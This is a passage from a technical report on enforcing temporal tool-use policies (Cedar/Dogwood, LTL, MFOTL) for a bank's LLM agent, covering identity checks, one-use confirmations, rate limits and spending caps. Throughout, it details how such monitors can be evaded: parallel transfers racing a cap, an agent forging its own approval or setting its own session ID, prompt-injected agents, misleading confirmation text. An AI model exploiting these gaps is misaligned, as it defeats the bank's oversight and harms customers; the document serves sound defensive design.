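Like the dispute rule in the previous section, R2 works only if another rule permits the earlier action, here `verify_identity`. Without that permit, R2 would never allow anything. AWS's log-only mode, which shows what a policy would decide before it takes effect, should reveal the problem.

An overly broad `permit` is harder to notice. The Cedar version of R1 began with a rule that permits everything. If the bank leaves that rule in place, R2 has no effect, because one true `permit` is enough to allow a request. The bank must either replace the general rule with a separate `permit` for each tool or write R2 as a `forbid` that applies when no matching check exists.

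#### Requests and responses

R2 needs to match a response from `verify_identity` and include the line `output.verified: true`. If it matches `verify_identity::request` instead, the agent can ask for an identity check, Ann can give the wrong answers, and the agent can still open her account because the log contains the request. Matching the response without that line has the same problem, because a check that returns `verified: false` has run without an error and so also produces a response.

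R6 has to match the response to `open_document` because the label arrives with the document. If the agent issues an outside mail in parallel with `open_document`, the mail will go through, but it cannot contain anything from the document because the agent wrote it before receiving the document. The short delay before AWS's service records a response is a bigger problem. Under R2, a late entry causes an unnecessary refusal and the agent can try again, but under R6 it could let through a mail that the agent wrote after reading the document.

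The bank can close this gap if it can recognize confidential documents from the inputs, for example by their folder. The rule can then match the request, so the ban begins when the engine authorizes opening the document rather than when it arrives.

#### Windows and gateways

AWS's service limits windows to 24 hours, which, like the empty history of a new session, makes R2 stricter than the bank intended and R6 looser. A shorter window copied from an example, such as one hour, would make R6 almost useless for an agent that works through the night. The simplest fix is for the host program to end every session within 24 hours and clear the model's context at the same time, so that `within 24h` means the same as "ever in this session".

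The field `eventResource: resource` also narrows the match. In AWS's service the resource is the gateway, so opening a document through one gateway does not set off a ban on sending mail through another.

### What R6 does not catch

R6 applies to events and does not track information. Suppose the agent opens a confidential memo about Ann and then writes to her, "We will call you tomorrow." The message reveals nothing if the agent would have sent it whatever the memo contained, but it does reveal something if the agent sent it only because the memo recommends closing her account. The trace is the same in both cases. Schneider used an argument of this kind to explain why no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on information flow. Whether information has flowed depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor observes only the current one.

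According to Schneider, monitors that prevent information flow do so by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks harmless actions. R6 does this for mail, where it blocks even a note about opening hours, but it leaves other routes open. `answer_dispute` sends text to a customer, a colleague can forward an internal mail, and a search tool might return a passage from a confidential document without any `open_document` event. InfoQ lists a broader version among the constraints teams want: "stop contacting external parties after touching confidential data". To follow it, the bank would have to cover every tool that reaches outside. Covering `answer_dispute` would bring R6 into conflict with R7, because an agent with an open dispute could no longer answer it after opening a confidential document.

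R6 also relies on the label, so a confidential document labeled "internal" does not set it off. Garg and colleagues likewise rely on message tags in their health-privacy rule, and they note that a tag may not match the content.

A stricter approach is to keep the two activities completely separate. Fong describes a scheme that sorts programs by what they do, so that a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files. The bank could similarly let a session either open confidential documents or write to outsiders, but not both. In Dogwood this takes two `forbid` rules, because each rule blocks only one order. A session that had sent a routine email to a customer could then no longer open a confidential document, so many tasks would need two sessions.

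### Prohibitions after a denial

The event that sets off a prohibition can also be a refusal, as in AWS's ban on transfers after a denied balance lookup. With the bank's tools:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 3m Action::"read_account"::error{
        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

This rule has R6's form with a time limit, except that the earlier action was denied and so never took place. Fong's monitors record just the actions they have allowed, so they could apply the rule only if the denial counted as an event, as it does in AWS's log. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) uses a closely similar rule, a ban on logging in within three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule because it controls the login.

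The rule above has no `input.customer` line, so a denied request for Bob's account also blocks a transfer for Ann. The bank may want this, because a denial can be a sign that someone has hijacked the agent with a planted instruction, and a rule that matched the customer would let the attacker move on to another customer's account. If the bank wants a denial to block transfers only for the same customer, it can add the line, because error events keep the inputs of the denied call.

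The rule works less well alongside R2. Suppose the agent forgets the identity check and asks for Ann's account. R2 blocks the request, so the agent runs the check, reads the account and requests the transfer Ann asked for. The engine blocks the transfer because the first attempt logged an error less than three minutes earlier. The error event does not include the reason for the refusal, so the rule cannot make an exception for an agent that has corrected its mistake.

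Watching for errors from `transfer` itself would be worse, because each refused retry would leave a new error and restart the three minutes. An agent that retried every minute would never complete a transfer.

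## Consent before action

Under R2, one identity check lets the agent read Ann's account any number of times. R3 is stricter, because each confirmation covers a single transfer of one amount to one payee and expires after an hour. The bank's wording doesn't cover customers who change their minds, but few banks would want to send the money after Ann has said no. With that case included, a confirmation must meet six conditions under R3.

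| Demand | What the formula needs | Weakest temporal logic that has it |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | `once` | LTL |
| It came from the customer | A variable for the customer, and an event the agent cannot forge | First-order temporal logic |
| It names this payee and this amount | Variables for both | First-order temporal logic |
| It is less than an hour old | A time window | Metric temporal logic (LTL with time windows) |
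| The customer has not withdrawn it | `since`, with variables if a withdrawal names a payment | LTL or first-order temporal logic |
| No transfer has used it | `since`, or an identifier if a customer may confirm the same payment twice | LTL for `since`, first-order temporal logic for identifiers |

### From AWS's one-use rule to R3

AWS documents a rule for one-use approvals, in which a balance lookup stands in for the approval. With the bank's tools it becomes:

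```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"transfer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
    since within 1h
    Action::"ask_confirmation"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.confirmed: true
    }
};
```

The condition holds if a customer confirmed something in the last hour and no transfer has completed since. It says nothing about who confirmed, or which payment, so the bank has to add three fields to each predicate:

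```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"transfer"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
        input.payee: context.input.payee,
        input.amount: context.input.amount
    }
    since within 1h
    Action::"ask_confirmation"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
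        input.payee: context.input.payee,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.confirmed: true
    }
};
```

Both the confirmation and the transfer predicates need the fields. If only the confirmation had them, a completed transfer to Birch would use up a confirmation for Alder. If only the transfer had them, a confirmation for Birch would allow a transfer to Alder.

AWS has published several approval rules for Dogwood. The table compares four of them, none of which covers all of R3.

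| AWS example | Fields the approval must match | Lapses after | One use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | None | 1 hour | Yes |
| Sale of shares | Stock and number of shares | 1 hour | No |
| Refund over $500 | Disputed charge | 30 minutes | No |
| Trade over $25,000 | None | 24 hours | Yes |

In the refund example, the supervisor sees a charge but no amount, because the approval tool takes only the charge's ID. The agent can then make repeated refunds of any amount against that charge until the half hour is over. In the trade example, trades under $25,000 need no approval but still count as completed trades. If an advisor approves a $30,000 trade and the agent makes a $15,000 trade first, the small trade uses up the approval and the engine blocks the large one.

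*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* defines Agent-C's `Before` predicate, which resembles the share-sale rule. The predicate requires at least one earlier matching call, and the same earlier call can satisfy it for any number of later ones.

### Three traces

The one-use rule and its correlated version can be tested on short traces. In these traces, every transfer is for $400 and every confirmation is less than an hour old.

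| Trace | R3 allows | One-use rule allows | Correlated rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmation for Alder, then two transfers to Alder requested before the first completes | One | Both | Both |
| Two confirmations for Alder, then two transfers to Alder, one after the other | Both | The first | The first |
| One confirmation for Alder, then a transfer to Birch | None | The transfer | None |

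The correlated rule gets the last trace right but fails the other two.

In the first trace, suppose the agent requests transfers at 10:02:01 and 10:02:02, and the first returns at 10:02:03. When the engine decides on the second request, no transfer has completed since the confirmation, so it allows the second as well. AWS's service decides requests one at a time within a session, but that doesn't prevent this, because the two decisions are already a second apart. AWS's advice to wait for each response doesn't help either if the agent is looping or following a planted instruction.

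Matching on transfer requests instead of responses would make things worse, because each request would match itself and the engine would refuse every transfer. Temporal logic has an operator for this, `previous p`, which is true at a position if p is true at the position before it. With `transfer(p, a)` for a request to pay amount *a* to payee *p*, the rule is:

```
transfer(p, a) implies
    once within 1h confirmed(p, a)
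    and previous ((not transfer(p, a)) since confirmed(p, a))
```

The time window has to stay outside `previous`. If it were inside, a monitor would measure the hour back from the event before the transfer, so the confirmation could be more than an hour old when the transfer happens.

If the policy counts requests, a transfer that fails because the bank's system is down still uses up the confirmation, and the agent has to ask Ann again. This is probably the right choice for payments, since an error message doesn't prove that no money moved. Similarly, the monitor in *LEANGUARD* reserves an admitted call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a one-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

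In the second trace, an ordinary one, Ann has two invoices from Alder for $400 each and confirms both payments before the agent makes either. After the first transfer completes, the latest confirmation is older than the latest transfer, so the rule blocks the second payment, although she confirmed it. The operator `since` can record whether a confirmation is open, but not how many are. The rule can also lose a confirmation if Ann confirms the second invoice while the first transfer is still running, because the first transfer's response then arrives after her new confirmation and cancels it.

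### Withdrawn consent

AWS also documents a rule that permits an action only while "nothing has invalidated it since", which is the form a withdrawal needs. R3 can combine use and withdrawal:

```
((not transfer_done(p, a)) since within 1h confirmed(p, a))
and
((not withdrawn(p, a)) since within 1h confirmed(p, a))
```

The two halves could refer to different confirmations, but this doesn't change the result. If one confirmation has no transfer after it and another has no withdrawal after it, then the latest confirmation has neither after it. The policy uses two `since` operators, which is within AWS's limit of three per policy.

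The bank still has to decide which event counts as a withdrawal of consent. Suppose Ann confirms a payment at 10:00, the agent asks again at 10:10, and she says no, so the tool returns `confirmed: false`. The correlated Dogwood rule matches only `confirmed: true`, so her earlier yes still permits the transfer at 10:12. The bank should treat a refusal of the same payment as a withdrawal of consent. It also needs a cancel button whose event matches every payment by that customer, because someone who wants to stop everything will not list payees.

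R3 becomes too strict if a confirmation is lost and too lax if a withdrawal is lost. The bank therefore shouldn't depend on the agent to report that Ann wrote "wait, don't send it" in the chat. It can still give the agent a tool that records withdrawals, since a false one only blocks a payment, but it cannot give the agent one that records confirmations.

Events other than the customer's own words can also cancel consent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles rules in a variant of LTLf into finite automata. One of its rules says that after the agent has read untrusted content, sending anything requires reconfirmation. The printed formula has the form of R2:

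```
((not send) until confirmed) or (always not send)
```

The untrusted content does not appear in it. If the user confirms first, the agent then reads a web page with a planted instruction, and then it sends a message, the formula is satisfied. ContrAgent caught the test trace written for this rule, but that trace cannot have contained a confirmation before the send. A formula closer to the English rule is:

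```
always (send implies not ((not confirmed) since untrusted_read))
```

This forbids sending if the agent has read untrusted content and nobody has confirmed anything afterwards.

### Why no finite-state rule can match confirmations to transfers

The two-invoice trace suggests replacing `since` with a count. Leaving the lapse aside, transfers of a given payment must never outnumber confirmations of it. No monitor with a fixed number of states can enforce this.

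1. Suppose a monitor with *k* states enforces the rule.
2. Consider the *k* + 1 histories that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, *k* confirmations of the same payment and nothing else.
3. There are more histories than states, so two of them, with *i* and *j* confirmations and *i* < *j*, leave the monitor in the same state.
4. Now the agent requests *i* + 1 transfers, one after another. From the same state, the monitor gives the same verdicts in both cases.
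5. After *i* confirmations it must refuse the last transfer, and after *j* confirmations it must allow it. It cannot do both.

Every LTL formula has a monitor with a fixed number of states, so LTL can't express the rule either. Variables for payee and amount don't help, because all the events in the proof have the same payee and amount. Time windows don't help if all the events have the same timestamp.

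The proof holds only if the number of open confirmations is unlimited. If the bank allows at most five for the same payment, a monitor with six states is enough. But the bank would then need another rule to stop the agent from asking for a sixth.

A language with aggregation can compare the number of confirmations with the number of transfers, but the comparison can give the wrong result because confirmations lapse after an hour. Suppose Ann confirms a payment at 09:00 and the agent makes it at 09:50. She confirms another at 10:15, and the agent requests it at 10:20. The last hour then contains one confirmation and two transfers, including the requested one, so a rule that counts only that hour refuses a valid payment. A rule that counts the whole session can allow an unconfirmed payment at 10:00, because it still counts a confirmation that lapsed unused at 09:00.

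R3 also doesn't specify which confirmation a payment uses, and the count doesn't show it. If Ann confirms the same payment at 09:00 and 09:50 and the agent pays once at 09:55, a second payment at 10:30 is valid only if the first used the 09:00 confirmation. Otherwise, the only confirmation left has lapsed.

### Giving each confirmation an identifier

The bank can settle all of this by having `ask_confirmation` return a new identifier each time, which the transfer has to cite. With *i* for the identifier, *c* for the customer, *p* for the payee and *a* for the amount, R3 becomes:

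```
always for every i, c, p, a:
    (transfer(i, c, p, a) implies
        once within 1h confirmed(i, c, p, a)
        and not previous once (for some d, q, b: transfer(i, d, q, b)))
```

The last line requires that no earlier transfer has cited *i*, whatever its customer, payee and amount. Ann's two invoices now have different identifiers, so the agent can pay both, and each request specifies whether it relies on an older or a newer confirmation.

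This is consistent with the proof because the monitor's memory is no longer fixed. It stores a set of identifiers that grows with the number of open confirmations. The monitor needs to track only whether each identifier is open, and it can delete the entry an hour after the confirmation. Apart from the time window, the formula uses only first-order temporal logic, with no counting.

In Dogwood, a `permit` checks the confirmation and a `forbid` blocks reuse:

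```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"ask_confirmation"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
        input.payee: context.input.payee,
        input.amount: context.input.amount,
        output.confirmed: true,
        output.confirmation_id: context.input.confirmation_id
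    }
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint). where
            (formerly within 1h
                (Action::"transfer"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.confirmation_id: context.input.confirmation_id
                } && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 1
};
```

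The count replaces `previous`, which AWS's documentation does not list as an operator. It includes the current request, so the first transfer that cites an identifier gives a count of one and the next gives two. Because the rule counts requests, it also stops the second of two parallel transfers. The `forbid` only needs to look back an hour because the `permit` already rejects any older identifier. A used confirmation can't be reused in a new session either, because the `permit` would no longer find it in the history.

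The bank could also write this in Cedar if the host program keeps a set of open confirmations and removes each one when the engine allows its transfer:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when {
    context.session.open_confirmations.contains({
        id: context.confirmation_id,
        customer: context.customer,
        payee: context.payee,
        amount_cents: context.amount_cents
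    })
};
```

The identifier matters here too. Without it, Ann's two confirmations would be identical records, and a Cedar set would keep only one of them.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a comparison of approval mechanisms in agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent's loop), found that OpenAI's Agents SDK already ties a call identifier to one exact set of arguments. If the arguments differ when the run resumes, the SDK rejects the run. Other runtimes are less strict. In CrewAI, for example, one piece of checking code can approve a call and a later one can change its arguments, so the enforcement point should compare the arguments with the approved ones after all the checking code has run.

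One of the runtimes used to run an approved call twice when someone replayed it. Its newer version runs the call once, but a rollback still causes a second run. The bank's rule would have the same weakness if an operator restored the event log to a moment between the confirmation and the transfer, because the restored log would contain the confirmation but not the transfer.

### Approval by two people

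Suppose the bank also wants two employees to approve any transfer above $2,000. A count of two approvals is not enough, because a manager who presses the button twice would satisfy it. The formula needs a variable for each person and has to say that they differ:

```
for some x, y:  x ≠ y
    and once within 1h staff_approved(x, i)
    and once within 1h staff_approved(y, i)
```

Dogwood's `count_distinct_within` should give the same result for any number of people, but the policy author has to choose the right field. The obvious choice, `eventPrincipal` (the caller who made the recorded request), does not work on AWS's gateway, which keeps a separate history for each caller, even under the same session ID. If two managers record their approvals by calling the gateway themselves, neither approval appears in the history used to decide whether the agent's transfer is allowed.

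If authentication were turned off, callers with the same session ID would share one history, but the gateway would have no caller identities to compare. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes temporal policies on such gateways as advisory only.

The approvals therefore have to enter the history through the agent's own calls. The agent calls a tool that contacts an employee through the bank's staff app, and the tool returns the employee's ID and answer. Every such event has the same principal, so the rule has to count different values of `output.approver` rather than different principals.

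A simpler method avoids counting. The bank creates one tool that contacts only tellers and another that contacts only managers, and the rule requires a positive response from each. This works if nobody belongs to both teams. Like the other versions, it compares staff accounts, so an employee who has two accounts, or a colleague's password, can still act as two people.

### Who writes the confirmation

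R3 fails if the agent can create the event that the formula checks for. In AWS's one-use example, the agent makes the balance lookup that stands in for the approval, so it can renew its permission at any time. This flaw is harmless in an illustration, but it would matter if someone copied the rule into a real policy.

The private-bank rule for large trades looks for `input.status: "approved"` in the approval event, but the caller writes that input. If the agent can call `approve_trade`, it can approve its own trade, provided the tool returns without an error. The rules for share sales and refunds instead check `output.approved`, which comes from the tool.

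Matching an output is still not enough if the agent controls what the customer reads. Suppose `ask_confirmation` took a payee, an amount and a message written by the agent. Ann could read "Please confirm $40 to Alder" while the amount field contained $400, and the formula would find a match. The tool should build the message from the same fields that the rule compares. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that every runtime with structured arguments leaves this display to the company that builds the agent.

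Some tools let the person edit the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a LangChain prompt that lets the user approve, edit or reject a request. If Ann changes $400 to $300, the input of `ask_confirmation` still contains $400. A rule that compares the transfer with that input would allow $400 and refuse the $300 she chose. If the bank allows editing, the tool has to return the final payee and amount, and the rule has to compare the transfer with those outputs.

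The survey also lists products, such as ChatGPT Actions, whose approvals refer to the tool rather than the literal command. An approval recorded that way contains no more information than an LTL atom, so no formula can recover the payee from it.

LEANGUARD keeps approval records outside the agent's control. The model proposes an ordinary tool call, and the host program gets the facts the policy needs from the company's own system. A confirmation is valid once, for the exact proposal and for the state of that system when the customer confirmed. If the relevant state has changed, the confirmation is no longer valid, even if it is only a minute old. This serves the purpose of expiry better than R3's one-hour limit, but the bank has to decide which changes matter. If every change to Ann's balance cancelled her open confirmations, paying her first invoice would cancel her consent to the second.

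## Rate limits and running totals

R4 allows the agent at most three transfers in any five minutes, and R5 limits their total to $5,000 in any 24 hours. Neither rule depends on which confirmation a transfer relies on, as R3 does.

### Caps without a time window

LTL can already cap the number of transfers in a session. An enforcement point needs the cap as a condition on the current request, so let `earlier p` mean that p was true at some event before this one. With a cap of three, the enforcement point blocks a request if this formula is true:

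```
transfer and earlier (transfer and earlier (transfer and earlier transfer))
```

A formula that caps transfers at *k* needs *k* + 1 copies of `transfer`, so each extra digit in the limit makes the formula about ten times longer.

The formula is hard for people to write and check, but the monitor is small. It needs one state for each count from 0 to *k* and one for a violation, so a cap of fifty takes 52 states, which fit in six bits.

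In principle, LTL can also express a lifetime cap on money. If all payments are in whole cents, a monitor for "at most $5,000 per session" needs 500,002 states, one for each total and one for a violation. (No fixed number of states could track the unmatched confirmations in the previous section.) The total never falls, so the monitor never returns to a state it has left, and every property with such a monitor has an LTL formula. But the formula would need a separate atom for every possible amount and would have to cover every way of reaching the cap, so it would be too long for anyone to write or read.

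### Several events in one window

R4 has a window that all the counted transfers must share. The obvious attempt puts a window on each operator:

```
transfer and earlier within 5m (transfer and
    earlier within 5m (transfer and
        earlier within 5m transfer))
```

Each window here starts from the transfer next to it rather than the current request. Suppose the agent made transfers at 10:08, 10:12 and 10:16 and asks for another at 10:20. Each gap is four minutes, so the formula is true and the enforcement point blocks the request. But R4 allows it because only one earlier transfer falls within the last five minutes.

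Several theorems concern this weakness of metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time windows but no variables. In 2005 Patricia Bouyer, Fabrice Chevalier and Nicolas Markey proved that, on a sequence of timestamped events, no formula using only future operators can express the property "within two time units there is a *b* and after it a *c*". This property concerns the order of two different events rather than a count, but it also requires the events to fall within one shared window.

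In work published in 2007, Yoram Hirshfeld and Alexander Rabinovich considered operators of the form "p is true at least *n* times within the next unit of time" and proved that none of them can be defined from the ones with smaller *n*. Their result assumes continuous time, in which a formula has a value at every instant, and windows with whole-number lengths. Paul Hunter, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell showed in 2013 that plain metric temporal logic over continuous time can count if fractional windows are allowed.

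The trick is to cut the window in half. For "at least two transfers in the last five minutes", there are three cases:

1. One transfer is in the last two and a half minutes and one is in the two and a half minutes before that.
2. Both are in the recent half.
3. Both are in the older half. Then at some moment in the last two and a half minutes, one of them was exactly two and a half minutes old and the other was younger.

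If transfers occur at 10:16 and 10:17 and a request arrives at 10:20, the third case holds because at 10:18:30 the 10:16 transfer was exactly two and a half minutes old. A trace contains only events, and none occurred at 10:18:30, so a monitor has no position at which to evaluate that part of the formula.

Shankara Krishna, Khushraj Madnani and Paritosh Pandya proved in 2016 that adding a counting operator makes metric temporal logic more expressive over finite sequences of timestamped events. They considered formulas about the future, but reading the sequences backwards gives the same result for the past. None of these theorems is a proof about R4 itself, but they make it unlikely that plain windows are enough on a recorded trace.

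MFOTL avoids the problem by using variables. In the three-variable formula from the section on temporal logics, no window is nested inside another, so every window starts at the current request. Aggregation does the same without a variable for each transfer.

### Adding up money

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks event logs against MFOTL formulas with aggregation. One of their examples is a rule against fraud, under which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days:

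```
always for every s, u:
    (s = sum of a, for user u, over all (a, i) such that
             once within 30d (withdraw(u, a) and tp(i)))
    implies s ≤ 10000
```

The predicate `tp(i)` is true only at position number *i* of the log. MonPoly evaluates the negation of the rule and prints the values that satisfy it, so its output names the user and the sum. The example log has six withdrawals:

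| Day | Withdrawals | 30-day total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice $6,000 | Alice $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob $300, Dan $300 | Bob $300, Dan $300 |
| 20 | Charlie $2,000 | Charlie $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice $6,000 | Alice $12,000 |
| 60 | Charlie $9,000 | Charlie $9,000 |

MonPoly reports Alice on day 30. Charlie withdrew $11,000 altogether, but his two withdrawals were 40 days apart.

Without `tp(i)`, Alice's two equal withdrawals would count as one, and MonPoly would report nothing.

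Even `tp(i)` can miss a withdrawal, because MonPoly lets a log group simultaneous events at one position, as with Bob and Dan on day 20. If Bob had made two withdrawals of $300 at that position, they would still count as one. An agent that sends payments in parallel could produce such a group, depending on how the host writes the log. It is safer to distinguish transfers by a unique ID than by position.

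The paper also gives the window in two ways. The mathematical formula uses [0, 30), which excludes a withdrawal exactly 30 days old, and the file for the tool uses [0,30], which includes it. On day 60, Alice's second withdrawal is exactly 30 days old, so only the second version counts it. MonPoly's output is the same either way because $6,000 is below the limit. The bank should test R4 with two transfers exactly five minutes apart, and decide beforehand what the result should be.

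### R4 and R5 in Dogwood

Both rules are `forbid` policies, and the agent also needs a `permit` for transfers. R4 counts requests:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint). where
            (formerly within 5m
                (Action::"transfer"::request{
                    eventResource: resource} && tp(t)))) == n
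        && n > 3
};
```

R5 adds up the amounts, which are whole dollars here because the sum works on integers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long).
        (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (t: Timepoint). where
            (formerly within 24h
                (Action::"transfer"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
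                    input.amount: dollars} && tp(t)))) == spent
        && spent > 5000
};
```

Both rules include the current request. After transfers at 10:16, 10:17 and 10:18, a request at 10:20 brings the count to four, so R4 blocks it. With `n >= 3`, the rule would already have blocked the 10:18 transfer. In R5, `spent` is the total the agent will have transferred if this payment goes through, which is the amount the bank wants to cap.

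AWS's examples use different comparisons, so a copied rule may not match the intended cap. The example in AWS's gateway documentation denies a transfer once the total *reaches* 3,000, while AWS's retail-bank example denies one only when the total is *above* 50,000. The cap in this report's bank example is "at most $5,000", so its rule needs `>`. With `>=`, the rule would refuse the second of two $2,500 payments, even though R1 allows each one.

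The bank also didn't specify whose transfers R5 covers. The rule above adds up every transfer in the session, so if the agent serves several customers in one session, earlier customers can use up the limit for later ones. Adding the line `input.customer: context.input.customer` to the predicate gives each customer a separate total, as "for user u" does in the fraud rule. A total per customer protects Ann's account, while a total for the whole session limits how much a hijacked agent can transfer.

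A threshold can also come from the request. InfoQ reports that Dogwood has a `bind` operator that names a total so that a rule can compare it with the current call. The bank could use `bind` to refuse a refund larger than the sum of the customer's payments so far.

### Three transfers at once

The rules above count requests, but R5 is about money that has moved, which responses seem to record better. The table shows AWS's example from the first section, in which three parallel transfers of $2,000 are checked against a $5,000 cap before any has settled.

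| Decision on | Sum of responses | Verdict | Sum of requests, including this one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second transfer | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third transfer | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |
| Money moved | $6,000 | | $4,000 | |

The word `response` in place of `request` is the only difference between the two policies.

An agent can exceed a cap on the sum of responses even when it sends one transfer at a time, because the sum doesn't include the current request. If $4,900 has settled and the agent asks for another $2,500, a rule that forbids transfers when the settled total exceeds $5,000 allows it, and the day's total becomes $7,400. Adding the requested amount to the sum fixes this but doesn't stop the race. In the table, each of the three decisions would then compare $2,000 with the cap and allow the transfer.

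The bank's other clauses limit the damage somewhat. Suppose R5 uses the repaired sum of responses, $2,500 settled an hour ago, and the agent sends three transfers of $2,500 in parallel. The rule computes exactly $5,000 for each, so all three go through and the total reaches $10,000, twice the cap. R4 stops a fourth transfer if it counts requests. If R4 also counts responses, nothing stops the agent from sending fifty transfers at once.

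Summing requests works only if the engine records each one before deciding the next. AWS's service does this within a session. An engine that evaluated all three transfers before recording any would compute a total of $2,000 for each.

The sum also works only if the amount is among the tool's inputs. If the bank had a `pay_invoice` tool that took only an invoice number, the amount would first appear in the response, so a sum over requests couldn't include it. The bank could require the agent to pass the amount too, and have the tool refuse the payment if that amount doesn't match the invoice.

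### Requests that fail or never run

A limit that counts requests can block a payment because an earlier transfer failed. Suppose Ann pays Alder $2,000 at 09:00, and the transfer fails because Alder's bank is down. The agent tries again at 09:05 and succeeds. At noon Ann wants to pay Birch $2,000, but R5 blocks the payment because the three requests add up to $6,000, even though only $2,000 has left her account. A failed transfer counts for five minutes under R4 but for a day under R5.

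A policy that subtracted failed transfers from the running total, using the inputs in error events, would let an agent exceed its limit. According to AWS's event schema, a denied request also produces an error event, but only authorized requests produce request events. The policy would therefore subtract amounts it had never added. If an agent that had used up its $5,000 asked for a transfer of $2,600, R1 would deny it, but the denial would lower the computed total to $2,400 and make room for more payments.

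The formula has to match each failure with its own request. With *r* for the request ID:

```
total = sum of a over all (r, a) such that
            once within 24h requested(r, a)
            and not once within 24h failed(r)
```

A transfer now counts from the moment the agent requests it and stops counting if it fails. A denied request is never added to the sum, so its error doesn't change the sum. All three kinds of event in AWS's schema carry a `requestId`, so a Dogwood version looks possible. But the bank should subtract a transfer only when the error proves the payment didn't happen, because a transfer that timed out may still have gone through.

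AWS's descriptions conflict on whether denied requests count, as the first section noted. For R4, this determines how soon an agent can try again, but the effect on R5 is much larger. If denied requests counted, one mistyped request for $6,000 would stay in R5's sum and block every transfer for the next 24 hours, even though R1 had refused it. A planted instruction could block payments the same way with a single call.

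The bank can find out how its engine behaves with five small transfers, provided that only R4 is active:

| Time | Transfer | Count if denied requests are left out | Count if they are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | 1 | 1, allow | 1, allow |
| 10:01:00 | 2 | 2, allow | 2, allow |
| 10:02:00 | 3 | 3, allow | 3, allow |
| 10:03:00 | 4 | 4, deny | 4, deny |
| 10:05:30 | 5 | 3, allow | 4, deny |

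By 10:05:30 the first transfer is outside the window, so whether the fifth is allowed depends on whether the denied transfer was recorded as a request event.

### Any 24 hours or one calendar day

R5 uses a sliding window that ends at the current request, whereas many company limits apply per calendar day. If the agent transfers $5,000 at 23:50 and another $5,000 at 00:10, both payments stay within a limit of $5,000 per calendar day, but together they break R5 because $10,000 moved in twenty minutes.

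Short windows have the same problem. If a program counted transfers in fixed five-minute blocks, the agent could make three just before 10:05 and three just after. R4 rules this out because it applies to "any five minutes".

A sliding 24-hour cap is nearly always stricter than a calendar-day cap, since a calendar day usually lasts 24 hours. On the 25-hour day in autumn, though, a customer could pay $5,000 just after midnight and another $5,000 just before the next midnight. A bank whose written policy sets a cap "per day" could use a sliding window and stay within its policy on the other 364 days. But the rule would not express the clause in the sense of the first section, because it also refuses payments that the clause allows. Customers may also find a sliding window harder to follow. If Ann pays $2,000 at 09:00 and $3,000 at 16:00, she gets $2,000 of her allowance back at 09:00 the next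 day and the other $3,000 at 16:00.

In MFOTL, a calendar day is easy to express if the trace contains an event at midnight:

```
total = sum of a over all (a, i) such that
            (not midnight) since (transfer(a) and tp(i))
```

Each midnight event removes all earlier transfers from the running total. The host program has to record the event, and someone has to choose the time zone.

This is awkward on AWS's gateway, where events come from tool calls, so the host would have to call a `midnight` tool in every open session. Stamping each transfer with the date would also work, but only if the agent can't set the date itself.

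Until Dogwood has the planned calendar windows, the bank could also approximate them, clumsily, by writing one rule for each hour of the day. Each rule would combine a temporal condition with an ordinary Cedar condition on the time of day. Between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, for example, the rule would sum the last 15 hours, which covers the whole day so far and up to an hour of the day before. These rules would use 24 of the 25 temporal policies that the service allows.

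### Whose history the limit covers

As the first section noted, a limit on AWS's gateway applies only within a session that the caller names. If the bank starts a new session for each conversation, a customer who opens four conversations in a day can transfer $20,000 under R5.

Who counts as the caller depends on how the bank deploys the agent. If the agent runs on AWS's runtime, the session ID travels from the first gateway in a signed token that the agent cannot alter, as AWS's page on policy sessions explains. A hijacked model then can't reset its count, though whoever opens the conversation still can. If the agent runs elsewhere and has a command line and the gateway credentials, it can put any ID in the request header.

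AWS compares several ways of choosing the ID. It recommends a new one for each conversation, and a fixed one for each user where a limit has to hold across conversations, such as ten transfers a day. The choice affects the bank's other clauses as well:

| Session ID | R5 | R2 and R6 |
|---|---|---|
| New for each conversation | $5,000 per conversation | Work as intended |
| Fixed for each customer | $5,000 per customer in 24 hours | An identity check carries over to later conversations, and so does the ban on outside mail |
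| New for each request | Only limits the single payment | R2 blocks every account, and R6 never applies |
| One for all customers | $5,000 for all customers together | One confidential document stops outside mail for everybody |

R5 needs one session to cover all of a customer's conversations, but R2 and R6 need a separate session for each conversation. A request to the gateway carries only one session ID, so the bank can't have both. Chaining two gateways on AWS's runtime doesn't help, because the second gateway receives and uses the same ID.

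An ID made only from the customer's number would also stop working after any change to a temporal policy, because the change ends the open sessions. The bank would have to add a version number to the ID. Each new version would start with an empty history, so a customer who had already transferred $5,000 that day could transfer $5,000 more. Expiry after 24 idle hours doesn't cause this problem, because by then every event in the session is too old for R5's window.

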